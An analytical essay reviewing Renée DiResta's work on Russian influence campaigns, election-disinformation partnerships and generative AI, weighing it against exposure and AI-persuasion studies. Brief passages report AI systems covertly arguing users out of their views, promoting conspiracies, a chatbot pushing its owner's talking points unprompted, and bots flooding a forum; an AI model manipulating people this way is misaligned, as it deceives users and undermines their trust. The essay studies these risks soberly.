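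The study gives the election's share as 11% of the content and 33% of the engagement, but both percentages are too high because they divide the election figures by the non-election figures instead of by the total. The study's own counts (686,000 of about 7.2 million posts, and 82 million of 328 million engagements) make the shares about 10% and 25%. Election posts still drew more engagement per post than the rest, but mostly on Twitter.

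The study also complicates the essay's account of how tactics changed. On Twitter, the automated accounts mostly posted headlines and repeated other people's tweets, while employees ran the personas that argued with journalists and befriended activists. The agency was already infiltrating communities well before 2018. Legislators who concentrated on bots were therefore arguably making a worse mistake than preparing for the last war, because the bot-driven campaign they were preparing for had never quite taken place.

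### Reach and effect

In her essay for The Yale Review, DiResta wrote that, by Facebook's estimate, 146 million users "engaged with" the Russian material. Facebook had estimated only possible exposure. Stretch (2017), in *Testimony of Colin Stretch*, told the Senate for Facebook that 29 million people had received the agency's posts directly in their feeds and that, counting shares, about 126 million "may have been served" something from its pages over two years. Adding the Senate study's figure of 20 million affected Instagram users gives 146 million. So her number seems to count the people who might have had a post in their feed, whether or not they noticed it. Far fewer can have engaged, because the Facebook data recorded only 77 million engagements and one person can easily account for dozens.

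Stretch also testified that this material made up about one in 23,000 items in the news feed, and that an American user received roughly 220 items a day. At that rate, an average user would have received one Russian post about every 105 days.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) measured exposure for individual users, so they could look for heavily exposed people whom averages hide. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, found out afterwards how they had voted, and matched the answers to the posts in each person's timeline. One per cent of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. In the last month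 of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations.

Exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in people's views on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. The estimated effect on voting was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so unless the effect spread to people who weren't on it, even a 0.78-point shift among users would be less than 0.2 points across the whole electorate. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points.

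This is good evidence that Russian tweets didn't decide the election. It is weaker evidence of how heavy exposure affects people who might be open to persuasion, because one per cent of the sample is about 15 people, and heavily exposed users were mostly committed Republicans already. The study also leaves out Facebook and Instagram, where the agency built its closest relationships with Black audiences and urged them not to vote. Eady and colleagues add that the reaction to a campaign can do harm too, for instance if arguments about Russian interference make people trust elections less.

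DiResta credits a different Russian operation with more influence. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Renée DiResta on Social Media Warfare* in September 2020, she said that Russian military intelligence, which stole Democratic emails and passed them to WikiLeaks and the press, had a remarkable effect on what Americans talked about before the 2016 election. The first of the Clinton campaign's emails came out just after a recording of Trump boasting about groping women, and drew attention away from it. That is plausible, though we can't know what would have happened without the leak. The example fits awkwardly with the essay's contrast between costly hacking and cheap persuasion, because this operation began with a hack and relied on newspapers and television to spread the results.

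The essay's evidence on Brexit is even weaker. DiResta wrote that there was "reasonable suspicion" that information warriors had succeeded there. A British reader, David Webb, objected that both sides had campaigned on social media and that there was no evidence that such techniques had changed votes. The Senate study mentions Russian involvement in Brexit but gives her little support, because its examples are accounts aimed at Americans that used the result to promote Texan secession. In 2020 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the British government for never properly assessing whether Russia had interfered, so evidence is lacking partly because the government didn't look for it properly.

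In *Bad News*, a 2021 article for Harper's Magazine, the journalist Joseph Bernstein argued more broadly that disinformation researchers overstate how easily online messages persuade people, and so repeat Facebook's sales pitch to advertisers. The field had attracted money and prestige. The Atlantic's *How 'Big Disinformation' Can Overcome Its Skeptics* lists the European Union, Harvard and the Ford Foundation among the sponsors of the field's events and reports.

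Bernstein's charge applies to some of DiResta's writing from 2018. "The Digital Maginot Line" states that influence operations "can, and do, impact public opinion" but offers no measurement. The Senate study is more careful and says its data can't show how much the agency influenced the election.

DiResta's later view of persuasion is also more modest. In a February 2025 interview with the commentator Bill Kristol, she rejected the "hypodermic needle" model, in which people hear a message and change their minds. She prefers the two-step flow model from the 1940s, in which some people follow the news closely and their friends form opinions by talking to them. Influencers now have that kind of conversation with thousands of people at once.

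This is a better theory, but the Twitter evidence doesn't support it either. By election day, 75 to 80% of the exposures to Russian messages that Eady and colleagues counted came from retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that the respondents had chosen to follow. The messages were already arriving through intermediaries, and they still had no detectable effect. But seeing a retweet is not much like talking with a friend, so her theory may still hold for groups where people talk to each other.

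### Citizens in a war

If people form opinions by taking part, they aren't territory, since they choose whom to trust and spread the material themselves, often because they sincerely agree with it. DiResta's own idea of participation therefore undermines her essay's most memorable line.

The war picture works best for the Internet Research Agency, which had a hostile state behind it, a payroll, and false identities to expose. According to American prosecutors, the agency called its own work "information warfare". The picture works much less well for an American who believes a false rumour about ballots, because a government has to govern its citizens even when they are wrong, rather than try to defeat them as it might an enemy. And because nobody declares a warm war and nobody can surrender, any limits on speech that it justifies could become permanent.

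Another reader, Marcelo Rinesi, questioned whether the American government was on the right side. He argued that Trump and much of his party benefited from the same falsehoods as the attackers, so a plan that gave the government a leading role would fail. Others pointed out that the United States had spent decades manipulating politics abroad. When asked about this on The Jim Rutt Show in 2020, DiResta agreed that it had happened in the past but said she didn't think the country now operated in quite the same way. That was too generous, because a US military campaign was under way when she answered. Reuters reported in 2024 that the military had used fake accounts in 2020 and 2021 to turn Filipinos against a Chinese Covid vaccine.

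### Cooperation and the charge of censorship

In 2020 DiResta helped put part of her plan into practice. Her group at Stanford joined the University of Washington, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, in the Election Integrity Partnership. She said on The Jim Rutt Show that the partnership had links with the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, state election officials, civil society groups and the platforms, any of which could report a suspicious claim about voting. Researchers would look into the claim and, if it seemed serious, pass it to a platform or to officials who could correct it publicly. Platforms could check login and device records that outsiders can't see.

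The partnership examined claims about how to vote and whether the process was sound, but not what the candidates said about each other. DiResta explained that the researchers didn't separate foreign from domestic sources when they examined a claim, and she acknowledged that clear lines were much harder to draw for Americans. For example, a Texan secessionist invented in Moscow is a fake, but a real one who asks 30,000 followers to post the same message is an activist or possibly a spammer.

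Critics later called this arrangement part of a "censorship-industrial complex". Some said DiResta played a leading role in it and pointed to her student internship at the CIA, which she held over several summers until 2004. She told Kabaservice in 2024 that the accusations were "a gigantic ref-working campaign", meaning that powerful people were complaining about the referee to get later decisions to go their way.

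Her answer explains why some politicians pursued the story, but not whether the arrangement was sound. The partnership had no power to remove anything. Its final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), states that platforms acted on 35% of the links it sent them, usually by adding a label, and removed 13% of the links sent. Those figures don't fit the idea that researchers were giving the platforms orders. Still, some of the flagged posts were lawful speech by Americans, and a company may find it hard to ignore a request when the government that regulates it is involved. Critics could reasonably object on those grounds without believing in a CIA plot.

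In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to suppress posts about Covid and elections. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three, because they hadn't shown that the officials were likely to cause them future harm. The majority did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment or say where persuasion becomes coercion. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the pressure on Facebook had been coercive.

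By then the cooperation was shrinking. DiResta told Kabaservice that the Stanford Internet Observatory would concentrate on child safety and drop much of its work on state propaganda. The second Trump administration then dismantled most of the government's side. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence, and CISA put employees who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In April, the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. Platforms could still remove covert networks on their own, and Meta continued to report such removals in 2025.

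## How did these ideas lead to her concern about generative AI?

In her Ribbonfarm essay "The Digital Maginot Line", DiResta described how operators had switched from bots to personas once the platforms learned to catch them. She expected better AI to "rewrite the playbook yet again", perhaps as thoroughly as Germany's tanks had in 1940. She was thinking mainly of deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings.

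She expected people to believe fakes and to dismiss true recordings by hinting that someone had faked them. News coverage would then get no further than whether events had really happened. People worn out by doubt would trust the leading voices on their own side, whom she called "thought oligarchs". This argument is close to the one about factions that she published a year later, but it includes AI as a cause.

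Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone can dismiss a real recording as fake without using any AI. By 2020 some of Trump's supporters were suggesting that a computer had generated the tape of him boasting about groping women. But Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model "deepfakes" to democracy*, found that actual synthetic media still had very little impact on the 2020 election. Perhaps the only notable case was a campaign against Joe Biden's son Hunter, which used a false persona with a computer-generated face.

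### Personas at the price of bots

DiResta turned from video to text in September 2020, three months after the AI company OpenAI released a test version of GPT-3, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. Her essay for The Atlantic, *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite* (2020), begins with Alice Donovan, a fictitious freelance journalist invented by Russian military intelligence. Using her name, the agency pitched articles to the left-leaning site CounterPunch for 18 months and placed a handful. It also invented the staff of a body called the Inside Syria Media Center.

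The agents behind these personas had a lot to write and got careless. They copied articles from *The New Yorker* and other publications, recycled their own work and stole profile photos, all of which investigators could trace. The Internet Research Agency later tried to avoid these mistakes with a fake news site called PeaceData. It used computer-generated faces and hired American journalists, who didn't know whom they were working for, to write original articles. Some of the journalists then gave interviews about the experience. A text generator can supply original articles without plagiarizing or involving people who could later talk to the press. DiResta had GPT-3 write parts of her essay to show how good it already was.

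DiResta had warned since 2016 about small groups with large apparent followings, and a good text generator offers such groups convincing personas at close to the price of bots. The price comparison is an inference from her 2020 essay, which discusses the cost of human labour and the clues that tired writers leave but doesn't directly contrast bots with personas. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023), a later report that DiResta wrote with five co-authors, comes much closer to making it. The report explains that platforms caught bot networks because the accounts posted identical text, and that some well-funded operators then moved to personas. If a model gives each account its own wording, even a small group can look much larger than it is.

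Her Atlantic essay also contains evidence against its own title. Very few of the Inside Syria Media Center's articles reached a mass audience. By 2016, China's paid commenters were already writing an estimated 450 million comments a year by hand. A shortage of text doesn't seem to have held either operation back. DiResta argues that an operation can succeed without being popular, by spreading confusion or cynicism. That may be true, but it leaves no obvious way to tell a successful operation from one that everybody ignored.

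### What cheap text saves

The 2023 report grew out of a workshop that OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and a Georgetown research centre held for 30 experts in October 2021. It uses a framework by the disinformation researcher Camille François, who separates a campaign's actors, behaviour and content. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to change all three. Lower costs would attract more actors, including firms that run campaigns for hire. Operators could post on a larger scale and try new tactics, such as chatting with targets one at a time. Foreign operators would make fewer mistakes with slang, and investigators would find less copied text.

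They also worked out when a model saves money. Suppose a worker can write W posts an hour or review R generated posts an hour, and a share p of the generated posts is good enough to use. Reviewing then yields p × R usable posts an hour. If running the model costs almost nothing, it saves money whenever R/W is greater than 1/p. If one generated post in five is usable, the worker has to review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one for the model to be cheaper.

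Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and writes ten posts in that time. Each post costs $2. If the same worker can review 100 generated posts an hour and keeps a fifth of them, each usable post costs $1. If every generated post is usable, the cost falls to 20 cents. If the operator trusts the model enough to skip the review, only the computing cost remains. The supply becomes "essentially infinite", as DiResta put it, only when nobody has to read the output first. The models of 2022 still rambled and made obvious mistakes, but current ones are reliable enough that an operator could often skip the review.

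However, writing is only one of the things a campaign needs. Goldstein and colleagues list four, and each gives defenders a chance to intervene.

| What a propagandist needs | Examples of what could get in the way |
|---|---|
| A capable model | Controls on AI hardware; training data that makes a model's output traceable |
| Access to the model | Stricter usage rules; new norms about releasing models |
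| A way to distribute the text | Proof that a person is behind an account; records of where content came from |
| An audience that believes it | Media literacy; AI tools that help readers check claims |

DiResta and her co-authors didn't endorse any particular measure and thought no single one would be enough. Controls on access look weakest, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. That leaves much of the work of limiting misuse to the platforms and the audience. In one case they describe, a researcher retrained a public model on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum, and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there.

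### Proving that someone exists

DiResta predicted in 2020 that readers would give up judging whether each post was authentic and look instead at who had posted it. She worried that this could lead to people having to verify their identity before joining public debate, which she called "dystopian in its own way". She pointed out that Madison and his co-authors had published the Federalist Papers under the pseudonym Publius.

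Four years later she was a main author of a proposal meant to avoid that choice. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue that AI is making false accounts harder to recognise and cheaper to run in large numbers. Their remedy relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography.

A trusted body, such as a government tax office, would give each person at most one credential. Its holder could prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The holder would have a different pseudonym on each site, and the sites and the issuer couldn't link these pseudonyms even if they pooled their records. But a site could detect when somebody used the same credential to sign up twice, so it could limit each person to one verified account and keep out people it had banned.

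Adler and colleagues acknowledge several dangers. People without a credential might lose access to services, issuers might gain too much power, and criminals might steal or misuse credentials. Holders might also speak less freely if they didn't trust that their privacy was protected.

Another limit of the design is that a credential shows only that an account has a person behind it, not that the person is honest or wrote the posts. In November 2025, X began to show where accounts were based, and DiResta wrote in her newsletter about loud "MAGA patriot" influencers who turned out to be in India, Pakistan or Nigeria. Those people could all qualify for a credential. The scheme would do more against an operator with 500 false accounts, who would have to obtain 500 credentials. It would also rightly let through real activists, such as the opponents of SB277.

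### Finding an audience

The people who first used AI-generated images on a large scale mostly wanted money. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 such images, typically of log cabins, children or wood carvings. The pages had a median of 81,000 followers. Some sent visitors to websites full of advertising, while others offered products that didn't exist. A picture of Jesus as a crab drew 209,000 reactions. A generated picture of a kitchen was one of the most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views. Many commenters thought the images were real, and some congratulated a child on a painting when both were AI-generated.

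DiResta and Goldstein suspect that Facebook's recommendations helped spread AI-generated images. Posts from sources that users had no connection to rose from 8% of feed views in mid-2021 to 24% by the third quarter of 2023. Unlike the group suggestions that had alarmed DiResta earlier, these posts could reach people without their joining or following anything. But the percentages cover all posts, so they don't show how many people saw generated images through recommendations. The two researchers also noticed more generated images in their own feeds after clicking on some for the study. Like DiResta's early evidence about anti-vaccine groups, this is weak evidence because it comes from personal observation.

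Fifty of the pages had changed their names, and the old name often referred to a completely different subject. One page had belonged to a touring band with about 9,400 followers until someone took it over in December 2023, renamed it "Life Nature" and began posting generated images. It gained some 300,000 followers in about a week, a jump that DiResta and Goldstein found suspicious. The images cost the operators next to nothing, but an audience was harder to get, so they stole pages and apparently faked followers.

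DiResta's book *Invisible Rulers*, published the same year, is largely about how people get an audience. Its title comes from Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, who wrote in 1928 that unseen people shape what the public wants. DiResta attributes that power today to influencers, algorithms and crowds acting on one another. She described the process in an interview with Molloy, in *The machinery of modern propaganda*. An algorithm shows a person a rising story, the person reposts it or adds a comment, and friends who trust that person see it. Taking a side in public makes the person more committed to it. She borrows this point from Jacques Ellul, a French writer of the 1960s, who thought propaganda worked best when it got people to take part.

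AI-generated material can enter this process at any stage, but the process doesn't depend on it. DiResta told Molloy that AI could "manufacture unreality" or give people an excuse to deny real events. She also agreed with a journalist friend that debunking one fake picture of a burning car isn't much help, and that reporters should explain who wants the public to believe there is a riot, and why.

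DiResta has become more cautious in her claims about what technology changes. On her website, she now writes that new technologies "rarely create entirely new problems" but make old ones faster, cheaper and stranger, and that incentives turn ordinary tools into means of manipulation. She places propaganda, scams and AI slop (mass-produced junk) on one continuum. This view fits the Facebook study much better than her 2018 comparison with Blitzkrieg did. It also fits the cases she wrote about in the winter of 2025–26. In one, a crowd on X falsely accused a student of mass murder, and in another, a viral video about Somali-run daycares led to federal action. She attributes such episodes to politicians picking up online claims and lending them credibility, which they can do without AI.

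### Winning an argument and changing opinion

If AI were persuasive enough, a propagandist might need only a small audience. AI is certainly persuasive in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), either an AI model or a person tried to change British participants' minds about policy in a text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

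The debaters lost largely because they were slower. They took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation, true or not, was the best predictor of persuasion, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. These findings support DiResta's worry about unlimited supply better than her own examples did, since making more claims seems to help even within a single conversation.

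When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

One of their results seems to conflict with something DiResta told Kabaservice. She said anti-vaccine parents did well online because they told stories about their children, while health officials offered "a PDF with a bunch of statistics". In the experiment, human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Both can be true, because participants had agreed to a conversation and persuaders didn't have to win their attention first. Stories may be better at getting people to stop and read, which matters much more in a feed.

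DiResta's theory also depends on people passing the message on, and AI was less effective at getting them to do this. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. But when participants then wrote mock social media posts, the conversations promoting a conspiracy had little effect on what they wrote, while those debunking one had a large positive effect. If people behave the same way on real platforms, a chatbot can persuade people of a conspiracy theory without getting them to spread it.

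The best evidence on everyday use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). They assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

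The covert chatbot could argue its case only when economic policy came up, and most people presumably don't often discuss that with a chatbot. The small effect may therefore reflect how rarely it argued rather than how badly. Either way, it had little influence in ordinary use, which supports the conclusion of Velez and colleagues that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger. They didn't test a false persona that befriends somebody over months and then starts arguing openly. That would be closer to the infiltration DiResta described in 2018, with AI doing the work that used to require staff.

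### Is writing or reaching people the harder part?

In autumn 2026, several commentators noticed the same gap between experiments and the world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had a superhuman persuader, its effects ought to be visible by now, and they aren't. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks that AI probably doesn't beat professionals outside the laboratory. The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence about covert operations, which hide their work and whose effects are hard to measure even after exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues note reports that covert operations and ordinary campaigns already use AI to hold conversations with the public, but this doesn't show that the conversations are effective.

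Reach now looks like the main obstacle for propaganda aimed at the general public. In the debating experiment, AI was about one and a half times as persuasive as the elite debaters, but the kitchen picture on Facebook got nearly 500 times as many views as the median page in that study had followers. Hackenburg and colleagues write that exposure generally varies far more than persuasiveness, and that a 14-minute conversation, the median in their main experiment, is hard to arrange with people who aren't being paid.

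Easily produced text matters more where someone is obliged to read it. Goldstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3. On some topics the legislators answered the GPT-3 emails only slightly less often, and on others there was no difference. A student also submitted generated comments to an Idaho consultation on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and volunteers couldn't tell them from comments by people. In both cases the messages reached their readers without passing through a ranking system. These cases resemble the fight over SB277, except that the few people behind the messages would no longer need recruits or much time.

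Companies that run chatbots don't have to look for an audience either. In May 2025 DiResta wrote about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, which had begun to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa whatever users asked it. If 50 million users of a chatbot disagreed with its owner about some policy, an effect the size of the one Velez and colleagues measured would change about 500,000 of their answers. Outsiders may also be able to influence what chatbots tell people. In November 2025 DiResta wrote about a campaign by Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, to have the encyclopedia treat *The Epoch Times* as a reliable source. She argued that whoever controls which sources Wikipedia treats as reliable controls what machines learn about the world, and then what people learn from the machines.
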